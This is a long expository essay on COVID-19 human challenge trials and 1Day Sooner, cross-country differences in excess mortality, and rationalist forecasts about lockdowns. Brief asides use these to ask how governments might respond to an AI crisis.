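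A challenge trial does not depend on the epidemic. Suppose researchers give 50 people the vaccine and 50 a placebo, then give everyone nose drops with enough virus to infect 60% of unprotected people. If about 30 of the placebo group and 12 of the vaccinated group catch it, the estimated efficacy is again 60%, with a wider margin, from about 31% to 77%. In June 2020 the FDA asked vaccine makers for a best estimate of at least 50% and a lower limit above 30%, so this trial of 100 people would narrowly meet the numerical criteria.

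In *Evaluating use cases for human challenge trials in accelerating SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, Nguyen, Bakerlee and colleagues (2021) estimated that a challenge trial could take as little as two months. Volunteers would spend two weeks in isolation to rule out earlier infections, at least two more waiting for the vaccine to take effect, and four under observation after exposure. Challenge data had already helped to license the first cholera vaccine that the FDA approved.

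### The case for infecting volunteers

The campaign grew out of *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith 2020), which a bioethicist and two epidemiologists published on 31 March 2020. They proposed first exposing small groups to rising doses of the virus until most became infected. About 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 would then get a vaccine or a placebo, followed by the virus. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the old and the ill, would receive it in an ordinary study of short-term side effects. Eyal and his colleagues thought this could bring approval forward by several months.

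Their ethical argument began with consent. Society already accepts volunteers who take risks for others, such as firefighters and people who give an organ to a relative. Eyal and his co-authors proposed to test whether volunteers understood the danger, and to guarantee them the best care even if hospitals were full. They added that many volunteers would probably catch the virus anyway, so the trial might only hasten an infection. The plan's aim of getting a vaccine sooner weakens this last point, because a volunteer who stayed at home might avoid the virus until the vaccine arrived.

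The risk was still small. Later estimates put the chance of death at roughly one in 10,000 for an infected 25-year-old, and about ten times that at 45. If a trial infected 60 people in their mid-twenties, the chance of a death would be about 0.6%. In the winter of 2020–21, starting vaccinations a day earlier could have saved hundreds of lives. The argument therefore depended much less on the danger to volunteers than on whether a challenge trial would save time.

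### Objections and replies

Doctors can cure volunteers who become ill in a malaria or cholera challenge trial. In *Reporting COVID-19*, an interview from August 2020, the *Science* journalist Jon Cohen said the ethics of a COVID-19 challenge trial would depend partly on whether the disease had a similar "rescue treatment". The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked an expert group to study such trials, and *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group* (Levine, Abdullah and colleagues, 2020) listed the lack of a rescue treatment among the main obstacles.

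In *A COVID‐19 human viral challenge model*, Lambkin‐Williams and DeVincenzo (2020) could draw on their own experience to answer the objection that COVID-19 had no effective treatment. In the early 2000s they had developed challenge studies for RSV, a common respiratory virus that had no effective treatment at the time. The review article *Vaccines for COVID-19* makes the same point about RSV and cold viruses, but notes that those infections clear up by themselves. COVID-19 nearly always cleared up by itself in healthy young adults too, but nobody could be sure of that in March 2020, and the long-term effects were unknown. The objection lost some force in June, when a British trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among severely ill patients.

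Levine and colleagues also warned that results in healthy young adults could not by themselves predict how well a vaccine would protect the elderly, who were most likely to die. Eyal and his co-authors had planned to check whether older people's blood showed the same immune response as that of protected volunteers, but researchers did not yet know which immune response indicated protection. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that an ethical trial aims to cause only mild illness, so a vaccine that prevented severe disease but not mild symptoms would look like a failure. Against later variants, the COVID-19 vaccines did roughly that, preventing severe disease but not mild illness.

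Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that challenge trials could be justified only if a successful vaccine would reach people quickly. Operation Warp Speed and its British counterpart largely addressed this concern by paying for manufacturing in advance.

Others feared that challenge trials could damage public trust. The death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, in a 1999 gene-therapy trial set that field back for years, and a death in a COVID-19 trial might have turned people against vaccines. Careful consent reduces this danger but cannot remove it. *Balancing altruism, risk and ethics*, Kestelyn's 2026 study of medical and public-health students in Vietnam, found cautious support for challenge studies, though less than for ordinary trials. Students were more willing to take part if a rescue treatment was available and if they trusted the institutions in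 charge.

The most damaging objection to the campaign came from 1Day Sooner's own research team, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote in May 2020 that preparation would take about eight months. A specialist factory would need four months to make and check a pure stock of the virus, and researchers would need another four to find a safe dose. The team concluded that challenge trials were unlikely to help any vaccine already in human testing, including Moderna's and Pfizer's. They still recommended starting preparations at once, in case the first vaccines failed or infections fell too low for field trials.

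### 1Day Sooner and three sets of officials

Josh Morrison, who ran a charity for living kidney donors called WaitList Zero, helped found 1Day Sooner in April 2020. Its first large grant came almost at once from Open Philanthropy, the main grant-maker in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *1Day Sooner — General Support (May 2020)* (2020) gives the amount as $500,000 and cites the paper by Eyal and his co-authors. Open Philanthropy added $600,000 that November. By the autumn, more than 38,000 people had told 1Day Sooner they were willing to take part in a trial. Signing up online did not commit them to taking part, but a trial needed a few hundred volunteers at most.

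The WHO was more open to challenge trials than critics of public-health agencies might expect. It published criteria for ethical COVID-19 challenge trials on 6 May 2020, and the group led by Levine later published a paper on how to build up to one in stages. Officials from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health co-wrote the paper.

In the United States, 35 members of Congress had asked the FDA in April to consider such trials. Government scientists began work on a challenge virus that summer as a fallback, but the government never ran a COVID-19 challenge trial. The FDA told companies in its guidance to aim for direct evidence that their vaccines worked, and by late July two large field trials were under way.

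The campaign probably did not cause Britain's decision to fund a human challenge trial, though it may have made the decision easier to defend in public. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, a review article, presents the British work as a response to 1Day Sooner's open letter of 14 October 2020, which more than 100 people signed, including 15 Nobel laureates. But the government announced £33.6 million for challenge trials only six days later. Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London, who led the study, told a 2025 symposium that the Vaccine Taskforce had commissioned the work early in 2020, according to Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*.

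### The British study

The first volunteers entered the study on 6 March 2021 and the last on 8 July, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. Britain had authorized the Pfizer vaccine three months before the study began, and more than 20 million people there had already had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The study aimed to find a dose of the virus that would safely infect more than half of those exposed, and to observe infection from the first hour, but it did not test a vaccine.

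Killingley, Mann and colleagues describe a cautious trial in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*. The team gave 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29 nose drops containing 10 TCID50 of virus, ten times the amount that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it. This was a tenth of the starting dose WHO advisers had suggested. Three people received the virus first. Under the protocol, the first ten volunteers got the antiviral remdesivir as soon as tests confirmed an infection. The safety board then judged this unnecessary, and nobody needed the antibody treatment the team kept ready.

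Two of the 36 turned out to have antibodies already. Of the other 34, 18 (53%) became infected, so the first dose the team tried was the right one. The findings were useful:

- Virus appeared in the throat within about 40 hours and peaked around day five. The nose still contained live virus for about ten days on average.
- People without symptoms could carry as much virus as people who felt ill.
- No one became seriously ill. The final version, *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, reports that 15 of the 18 lost some or all of their sense of smell. Five still noticed some change after six months, though only one still scored poorly on a smell test.
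- Rapid antigen tests tracked live virus closely. The team's model suggested that testing twice a week would catch an infection while 70–80% of the virus was still to come.

The last result supports what Mina and Tabarrok argued in the summer of 2020 about cheap rapid tests. But it came out in February 2022, two months before England ended free testing for most people.

### Would vaccines have come sooner?

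Many libertarians and rationalists were sure that human challenge trials would have helped against COVID-19. The December 2020 LessWrong post *We desperately need to talk more about human challenge trials* argued that they could have made testing much quicker and potentially saved an enormous number of lives. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan wrote in Cato Unbound (2021) that "the real risk is excessive caution". The Cato Institute's *Human Challenge Trials Were a Missed Opportunity* puts the losses from each week of delay at thousands of lives and, for the British economy, about £3.6 billion.

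The campaigners themselves were more careful. O'Neill McPartlin, Morrison and Rohrig, who made the case for 1Day Sooner in a BMJ debate, conceded that such trials were unlikely to speed up the first vaccines. The dates support this. If a government had ordered the virus on 1 April 2020, the day after Eyal and his co-authors published, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have produced results on 1 February 2021. With five months of preparation, the bare minimum according to Nguyen and colleagues, the results would have arrived on 1 November 2020. Pfizer announced its field results on 9 November. The British experience fits the longer estimate, since nearly nine months passed between the funding announcement and the last volunteer's arrival, although the work was no longer as urgent by then.

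Hardly anyone had expected field trials to finish so fast. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated several designs for a trial starting on 1 August 2020. It assumed that the vaccine would prevent half of infections and that a challenge trial would take 30 to 120 days to set up.

| Design | Predicted approval |
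|---|---|
| Field trial with six months of follow-up | November 2021 |
| Field trial with the best fixed length of follow-up | June–August 2021 |
| Field trial that can stop early | April–June 2021 |
| Challenge trial of 250 people | March–June 2021 |

In the model's best case for a challenge trial, it was a month faster than the quickest field trial and prevented 8,000 more American deaths. Pfizer began its final trial on 27 July 2020, five days before the start date in the model, and received emergency authorization on 11 December. The review took three weeks, compared with the four months in the model for preparing and reviewing a full application. Because the vaccine was about 95% effective, fewer cases were needed to show a difference between the vaccine and placebo groups, and a large autumn wave supplied those cases quickly. Field trials are fastest when an epidemic is at its worst,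 so the wave removed much of the advantage of a challenge trial.

*Clinical trials for accelerating pandemic vaccines* (Więcek 2022) found few attempts to weigh the risks and benefits of different trial designs. In his summary of the paper, Więcek notes that the FDA's demand for two months of safety data, rather than proof of effectiveness, set the date of approval. A challenge result on 1 November would therefore have helped only if enough safety data had been ready by then. The plan proposed by Eyal and his co-authors would not have supplied that data in time, because their large safety study was to begin only after the challenge trial had succeeded. Więcek thinks governments should have paid for every kind of trial, since a pandemic costs trillions.

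An earlier start might have helped. If a government had ordered the virus on 1 February and everything had gone as fast as possible, results could have come in September. Więcek cites a calculation by Tabarrok that starting vaccinations five weeks earlier in American nursing homes alone would have prevented 14,000 deaths. But that schedule would have required a factory, isolation rooms and an agreed protocol two months before anyone had made the proposal in print. The critics' claim of a missed opportunity therefore applies better to planning before 2020 than to regulators' caution during that year. The British study met no opposition from regulators, and it did not legally count as a clinical trial because it tested no medicine.

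The episode reflects fairly well on effective altruists as advocates. They built an organisation within weeks, and its researchers published the estimate that most weakened their own case. They were less successful at getting that estimate to their allies, who were still blaming bureaucrats for the delay a year later.

### Challenge trials since the pandemic

By the time researchers had a working COVID-19 challenge model, people had become hard to infect. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues gave the original strain to people who already had some immunity, and could not cause lasting infections even after raising the dose to 10,000 times the first study's (*Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, 2024). Singapore began a study with the later Delta variant. MUSICC, a consortium led by Imperial College and funded by the European Union and the vaccine fund CEPI,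 wants to use challenge studies to develop vaccines that block infection altogether. It was recruiting volunteers for its second study in August 2026.

Challenge trials for other diseases have shown more clearly what the method can do. Kalimuddin and colleagues describe an American dengue study in which vaccinated volunteers became infected sooner and had worse symptoms than unvaccinated ones. The study exposed a harmful vaccine early, with few people at risk, as Eyal and his co-authors had argued a challenge trial would. None of the 192 adults in a dengue vaccine trial in Bangladesh developed a dengue-like illness. Frontier's *Dengue virus controlled human challenge reveals that preexisting immunity shapes viral replication* (2026) summarises a National Institutes of Health trial in 45 adults, published in October. Chin's *A Canadian first* (2026) reported in September that researchers in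 Montreal and Halifax had begun Canada's first influenza challenge study.

Regulators from Australia and Europe told the 2025 symposium that challenge studies could not yet replace field trials of dengue vaccines, mainly because small groups reveal little about rare side effects or protection in everyday life. They were willing to consider challenge-study results alongside field data.

1Day Sooner has outlived its original purpose. Open Philanthropy gave it $2 million in 2021 to promote trials for neglected diseases and another $1 million in 2023. A further grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *1Day Sooner — General Support (2025)* (2025), provides $3 million over two years. The group also received money linked to the crypto exchange FTX, and after the exchange's fraud came to light it said it would return $350,000 to creditors, according to EA Forum's *1Day Sooner*. More than 40,000 people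 have signed up with the group. Since September 2025 it has placed staff in research teams to represent healthy volunteers. 1Day Sooner's *Ending Infectious Diseases, One Day Sooner* also promotes ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air.

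## Why some countries did far better than others

Every government faced the same virus in 2020, and none had a fully tested vaccine until December. Yet Peru had almost twice its normal number of deaths in 2020 and 2021, while New Zealand had fewer than normal. Differences this large rule out the pessimists' simplest argument, that no government can handle a fast-moving threat. How much hope these results offer for other threats depends on why some countries did well.

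### Counting the dead

Reported COVID-19 deaths are a poor basis for comparing countries, because some tested far more people than others and definitions of a COVID-19 death varied. Researchers therefore prefer excess mortality. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, 2.7 times the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments had reported.

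Experts had tried to predict which countries would cope. In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security charity, published the Global Health Security Index, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and ranked the United States first and Britain second. The table compares those ranks with the WHO's estimates of excess deaths, converted to yearly averages.

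| Country | Excess deaths a year per 100,000 people, 2020–21 | Preparedness rank, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 437 | 49 |
| United States | 140 | 1 |
| Britain | 109 | 2 |
| Germany | 73 | 14 |
| Sweden | 64 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 9 |
| Japan | Below zero | 21 |
| New Zealand | Below zero | 35 |
| Taiwan | Below zero | Not ranked |

Taiwan is not a WHO member, so its entry comes from *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. The paper lists Taiwan, Japan and New Zealand among seven places that had fewer deaths than expected over the two years.

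Even where every death is on record, nobody can observe how many people would have died without the pandemic. The WHO's range for the United States is fairly narrow, from 887,000 to 978,000 excess deaths. But for Germany, its statisticians first estimated 195,000, then cut the figure to 122,000. They had scaled up the German death counts for 2016–18, which made deaths seem to fall in 2019, and their model had projected the fall into 2020. *Mortality in Frankfurt am Main, Germany, 2020–2023* reports that other methods give Germany between about 55,000 and 203,000. For England and Wales, *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates 102,100 excess deaths in the first year, with a range from 75,300 to 128,600.

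Country rankings by excess deaths are more reliable than the totals. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2022), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, tried every possible baseline period for 33 countries and found that the totals changed a great deal but the rankings hardly changed. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, compared countries over 2020–22 and got nearly the same order after adjusting for age, with New Zealand lowest and Bulgaria highest. So Japan certainly did better than the United States, but the gap between Germany and Sweden is too small to mean much.

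Sweden's position also depends on the years chosen. *The aftermath of COVID-19* shows that Sweden had by far the highest excess mortality of the four large Nordic countries in 2020, but over 2020–22 it was level with Norway and Denmark, and Finland's was twice as high. Sweden had 60% of its excess deaths in 2020, while Norway had none until 2021, according to *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*. A three-year total doesn't count the two more years of life gained when a death is postponed from 2020 to 2022.

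### Did preparation help?

The first studies suggested that preparation was useless or even harmful. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that by July 2020, countries with higher scores on the index had somewhat more reported deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.31. This was partly because the virus reached rich, well-connected countries early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and Britain the correlation faded by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021. The early correlation also arose partly because well-prepared countries record more of their deaths.

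The largest study at the time tried to correct for such problems and still found no benefit. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues estimated how many people in each of 177 countries had caught the virus by September 2021 and what share of them had died. They adjusted both figures for things that governments cannot quickly change, such as age, altitude, climate and income. Neither figure was related to the index or to a similar set of WHO scores. Infections were lower where people had more trust in their government and in each other, and where there was less corruption.

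A year later Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about preparation. For each of 183 countries they calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at American rates.

They calculated the expected number by multiplying the American COVID-19 death rate at each age by the country's population of that age and adding up the results. Suppose American rates would produce 4,000 deaths in an old country and 800 in a young country of the same size. If the old country has 2,000 excess deaths and the young one 1,600, the old country has lost more people, but its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.5 and the young country's is 2. Before this adjustment, countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths per head (a correlation of 0.11). After it, they had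 clearly fewer deaths relative to the expected number (−0.39), and the link remained after adjusting for income.

Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to create the index, but they and their colleagues also published the check that most weakens their result. Their estimates of excess deaths came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. When they used figures from the WHO or *The Economist* instead, the link between the index and mortality disappeared. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* explains that the IHME had death records from only 74 countries and territories and relied on a statistical model for most others. Madden calls the IHME's estimates an outlier, and for Denmark they are up to ten times as high as other groups' figures.

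One part of the index, the "risk environment", did predict lower mortality whichever estimates Ledesma and colleagues used. It measures government effectiveness, inequality, infrastructure and trust in the authorities, none of which is specific to epidemics. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found much the same in 59 countries. Higher scores went with lower mortality in 2020 and 2021, but mostly because rich countries had both. Among rich countries alone, or poorer countries alone, the index predicted little.

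There is fairly good evidence that general quality of government saved lives, but only weak evidence that specific preparations, such as laboratories and emergency plans, did. The United States fits this pattern, since it had the top overall score but ranked only 30th of 57 rich countries for risk environment and 41st for mortality.

### Testing the explanations

Bollyky and colleagues attribute nearly half of the variation in deaths per infection to age. But age cannot explain the extremes, since Japan, at the low end, has one of the oldest populations in the world, and Peru, at the high end, has a fairly young one.

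Islands had an advantage. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025) tested dozens of proposed explanations for the differences in 2020 to find those that repeatedly appeared in the best-fitting statistical models. Maritime countries did better, probably because quarantine is easier at a port or an airport than along a land border. PHCC, a New Zealand public-health briefing service, reports that islands' preparedness scores had no meaningful relationship with their mortality. Closing the border early may have made up for weak preparation in other areas.

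Being an island gave a government the option of closing its border, but the government still had to act on it. New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020. Britain did not require arriving travellers to quarantine until June, and genetic sequencing later showed that they had brought in the virus more than a thousand separate times. Vietnam has a long land border with China, yet it had very few infections in the first year.

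Earlier epidemics helped some of the best performers. Taiwan, Singapore and Vietnam had dealt with SARS in 2003, and South Korea had changed its laws after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, which is one reason it had tests so early. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. But Japan, New Zealand, Australia and Iceland had no SARS outbreak and did just as well, so this experience wasn't necessary. People in parts of Asia might also have had some immunity from related viruses. Bollyky and colleagues tested a rough proxy for this, the number of local bat species that carry such viruses, and found that it explained only about 2% of the variation in infections.

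The finding about trust attracted the most attention. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have prevented 40% of the world's infections, and raising trust in government to that level would have prevented 13%. Vaccination is a plausible mechanism, since vaccination rates were also higher where trust was higher. But some of the surveys took place during the pandemic, when governments that were coping well would have gained trust as a result. Distrust between people is also closely correlated with corruption and inequality, so the 40% may include the effects of both.

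Administrative ability is the explanation with the most consistent support. Using WHO figures, Brown and colleagues found that stronger rule of law predicted lower mortality even after they accounted for which policies each government had adopted. They suggest that the difference in mortality came from how well governments carried out their policies. Peru, for example, ordered people to stay at home about a week before Britain did, but many Peruvians had no refrigerator and had to keep going to crowded markets. Most also had no bank account, so they queued outside banks to collect their emergency payments.

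In the *Lancet* study, adjustments for climate, altitude, income and other factors left about 60% of the differences in infection rates unexplained, and trust could explain only part of that. Some of the rest was luck. The virus spread in northern Italy for weeks before anyone noticed, and other governments learned from watching Italian hospitals fill up. The rest also includes every good or bad decision that the researchers could not measure.

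Czechia shows how much those decisions could matter. It closed its borders and made masks compulsory in March 2020, and had few deaths that spring. In August the health minister announced that masks would return, but the prime minister overruled him within days. By the end of 2021 Czechia, with under 11 million people, was among the ten countries with the most excess deaths in Madden's sample, alongside the United States, Germany and France. Its age structure, borders, institutions and level of trust are unlikely to have changed much over that summer.

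### China's exit

The 2019 index ranked China 51st, two places below Peru. Officials in Wuhan first reprimanded doctors who tried to warn colleagues, but the national government then sealed off the city on 23 January 2020 and stopped the outbreak within about two months. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by the end of September 2021 China had had one infection per 1,000 people, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. Chinese figures deserve some suspicion, but no plausible amount of concealment could account for such a large difference.

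Countries that used this strategy needed a safe way to end it. Hong Kong too had kept the virus at bay for two years, but many of its oldest residents were unvaccinated when the Omicron variant spread there in early 2022. The death rate among men aged 80 and over was a third higher that year than the year before, according to *Estimating changes in life expectancy in Hong Kong during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

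China's leaders had most of a year to learn from this. After street protests in November 2022, they dropped most controls on 7 December, at the start of winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. The virus spread through the country within weeks. China has published no reliable count of the deaths, but the government could have prevented many of them by giving more old people boosters first. New Zealand had followed a similar strategy but vaccinated most of its old people before it let the virus in, and it had fewer deaths than expected from 2020 through 2022.

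The Chinese state could carry out almost any order, which is what Cowen means by state capacity, but it was much worse at recognising when an order no longer served its purpose.

### Kulveit's five factors

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague who worked on epidemic models in 2020, used these differences to argue with fellow rationalists who had concluded that governments were bound to mishandle AI. In a discussion on LessWrong he named five things that seemed to have made a difference:

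- somebody with good models of what to do reached an advisory position at the moment when politicians panicked
- the country had earlier experience of SARS
- the balance between trust in institutions and trust in one's neighbours' wisdom
- raw technological capacity
- the government's ability to do many things in a short time

Kulveit thought the first and fourth factors could go better for AI than they had in the pandemic. He considered SARS irrelevant to AI and expected that the other two could develop either way. He guessed that in a crisis, a sensible person serving as the American president's main adviser could usually make the response moderately sane if the president followed their advice closely.

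The evidence that good advisers made a difference is anecdotal. Taiwan's vice-president in early 2020, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during the SARS epidemic. Britain is a counterexample, since some of the world's leading epidemiologists sat on its advisory committee and the government still acted late. This suggests that Kulveit's condition that politicians follow the advice closely is hard to meet. He also recalled that some policymakers did not understand exponential growth until a year into the pandemic, when they learned about it from an educational game he had helped make.

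Another participant replied that if good responses came mostly from factors that will be missing for AI, the variation between countries gives little reason for hope. This is true of experience with SARS, because no country has lived through a smaller AI disaster of the same kind. It is also true of being an island, since a sea border does not keep out software. However, the factor with the best statistical support, a government's general ability to carry out its decisions, is not specific to pandemics.

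Kulveit's main claim was that a bad early response was not inevitable, since he estimated that a good one was one to two standard deviations better than the median. If the quality of responses was normally distributed, about 31 of 195 countries would be at least one standard deviation above the median, and about four would be at least two above it. Competence would be fairly ordinary by the lower threshold but a rare accident by the higher one, and the pandemic data are too noisy to determine which is right.

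For AI, it also matters which countries did well. The United States and China build the most capable AI systems, and Britain is home to much of Google DeepMind. The United States and Britain both handled COVID-19 badly for rich countries, and China did very well for almost three years before it mishandled the end of its zero-COVID policy. New Zealand could protect its people from the virus largely through its own decisions, but it would have much less control over a dangerous AI system built in California or Beijing.

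## Lockdowns and the forecasts that missed them

In the spring of 2020, governments from New Zealand to Italy ordered most of their people to stay at home, and most people obeyed. Few of the rationalists who expected governments to respond badly had predicted this. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, a LessWrong post from that June by someone who had shared their pessimism, argues that they underestimated how strongly governments and the public would react once the danger was obvious (X-risks, or existential risks, are threats to humanity's survival). The post still considers them right about how slow, confused and unprepared governments would be.

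### What people had predicted

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing LessWrong member, made the gloomiest forecast, predicting on 1 March that half the world would catch the virus and that 190 to 760 million people would die. Robin Hanson wrote on 19 March that people "shouldn't have high hopes" if their government copied only a few surface features of China's policy. Two months later, New Zealand, Germany and several other countries had copied some of those features and suppressed their first outbreaks. Professionals also made wrong forecasts. Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive-care beds, but it didn't. Tara Kirk Sell, who studies pandemic preparedness at Johns Hopkins, had doubted that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

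The post also lists the behavioural scientists advising the British government, who were supposedly almost certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. But according to socialscience.international's *Covid And The Unforgivable Mistakes That Cost Tens Of Thousands Of Lives*, the theory of "behavioural fatigue", that people would soon tire of restrictions, seems not to have come from the behavioural experts on SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, found that several government teams handled behavioural science separately and that nobody was properly accountable for this advice. The prediction was wrong, since 97% of people followed the rules in the first lockdown.

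Dai's forecast is weaker evidence for the post's argument than it looks. Half the world's population was about 3.9 billion, so he was assuming that the virus would kill 5–20% of those it infected. Early data had greatly overstated how many patients needed a hospital. The post's author later put the fatality rate with overwhelmed hospitals at about 2%, which would have meant 78 million deaths, about five times the WHO's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. So Dai's error was mostly about how deadly the virus was, and less about how people would react to it. His forecast of infections nearly came true, since Bollyky and colleagues estimated that 43% of the world's population had already been infected by September 2021. The strong reaction mostly delayed infections, which still helped because hospitals had more room and many people in rich countries could get vaccinated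 first.

The author also looked for forecasts that had been too gloomy. The prediction website Metaculus and the superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, both expected fewer than 10 million deaths. Governments had reported about 5.5 million deaths by the end of 2021, so the forecasts were right by that count, but they were too low for excess deaths.

### Why the reproduction number settled near one

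The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. Suppose 1,000 people have the virus and each generation of infections takes about five days. The table shows the number of new infections in later generations.

| Generation | R = 2.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 6,250 | 1,000 | 490 |
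| 4 | 39,063 | 1,000 | 240 |
| 6 (one month) | 244,141 | 1,000 | 118 |

An R of 2.5 is roughly what an unprepared population could expect if people didn't change their behaviour in response to the virus. When cases rise, people stay at home and governments close things, which lowers R until cases fall, people relax and R rises again. Scott Alexander had noticed that R in the United States had been oddly close to 1 for a month or two, and wondered whether this kind of feedback was the reason. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* argued that it was, and named the reaction "Morituri Nolumus Mori", mock Latin from a Terry Pratchett novel for "we who are about to die don't want to". An update five weeks later reported that the American R had reached 1 for the third time, completing one full cycle.

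R settles at 1 because cases stay level only at that value. As long as R is higher, cases keep rising and people grow more cautious. An R of 1 doesn't determine how many people die. If people in one country become cautious at 100 deaths a day and people in another at 1,000, both countries may end up with an R of about 1, but the second will have ten times as many deaths.

Getting R well below 1 takes a deliberate policy. European lockdowns brought it down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and Wuhan's brought it to 0.4. At an R of 0.7, an initial 1,000 infections lead to about 2,300 more before the outbreak dies out. At 1.0, they lead to 73,000 more within a year. A government with even modest foresight can therefore prevent many infections by adding a little to the precautions that frightened people already take.

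The author was clear that fear does not supply foresight, such as stockpiling masks or having working test kits in January. How well a fearful reaction works also depends on how fast the threat moves. Cutting R from 2.5 to 0.7 means preventing 72% of transmission. The same percentage reduction would bring a virus with an R of 1.5 down to about 0.4, but one with an R of 8 only to 2.2, and that epidemic would keep doubling every few days. A reader added that staying at home protects the person who does it, so people might not react the same way to a danger they can't reduce for themselves. The author thought they might react that way to a slow AI crisis if the warning signs were visible for long enough.

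The reaction was both late and sudden. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, compares early 2020 to an experiment in which smoke poured into a waiting room. People in groups of three were much less likely to react than people alone, because each saw the others sitting still. Reports from China likewise had little effect until everyone changed their behaviour at once.

### Sleepwalk bias

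Stefan Schubert, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement, had described the pessimists' error four years before the pandemic. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he argued that people who predict disasters tend to assume that no one else will act to prevent them. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution. Many people expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, but most kept working because programmers had spent years fixing them.

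Schubert blamed the bias partly on laziness, since it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it. He also thought that forecasters confuse predictions with warnings. A flat prediction of disaster is a more effective warning than "There will be a disaster unless we act", which is not very alarming because everyone knows that somebody will act. The flat prediction may prompt people to prevent the disaster.

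Readers offered counterexamples. European diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, yet many lifeboats left partly empty. Traders before the 2008 financial crisis trusted the authorities to have solved recessions, and climate change has continued despite decades of warnings. Schubert replied that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, but less often than forecasters expect. One reader pointed out that testing this would take a representative sample of warnings. Nobody had one, so both sides were relying on examples they had chosen themselves.

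The conditions Schubert added after this discussion are more useful than the general claim. He thought sleepwalking more likely when a disaster arrives too fast, is hard to see, matters less to voters than their immediate concerns, can't be prevented unless rivals cooperate, or is technically harder to prevent than people thought. COVID-19 fits these conditions well. Governments did very little in February, when the threat was hard to see, and it became obvious only when Italy's hospitals filled up.

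At least one person used the idea to make a forecast in time. On 9 March 2020, an economist friend of Schubert's predicted that most rich countries would have fairly few deaths, but only because they would take drastic measures. He was right about the measures, but many people died in Britain and the United States.

### Did Britain lock down too late?

Britain is the best-documented case of a strong but bad reaction, because its official inquiry has examined the decision almost day by day. On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to keep their distance and asked households with symptoms to isolate, and on 23 March it imposed a compulsory lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) gives Hallett's verdict as "too little, too late". She concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter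 or unnecessary if voluntary measures had started sooner.

According to BBC News, Hallett found that Britain's attempt to contain the virus had failed by 12 March, but that scientific advisers did not recommend a change of strategy because they did not know how far the virus had spread. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containment.

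The best-known number in the report is an estimate, from a model by Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College, that a lockdown on 16 March would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that such a large effect from locking down one week earlier was "simply not credible". But the size is plausible, because if infections double in a week, acting a week earlier roughly halves the infections and deaths that follow. At an R of 2.5, infections would more than triple in a week.

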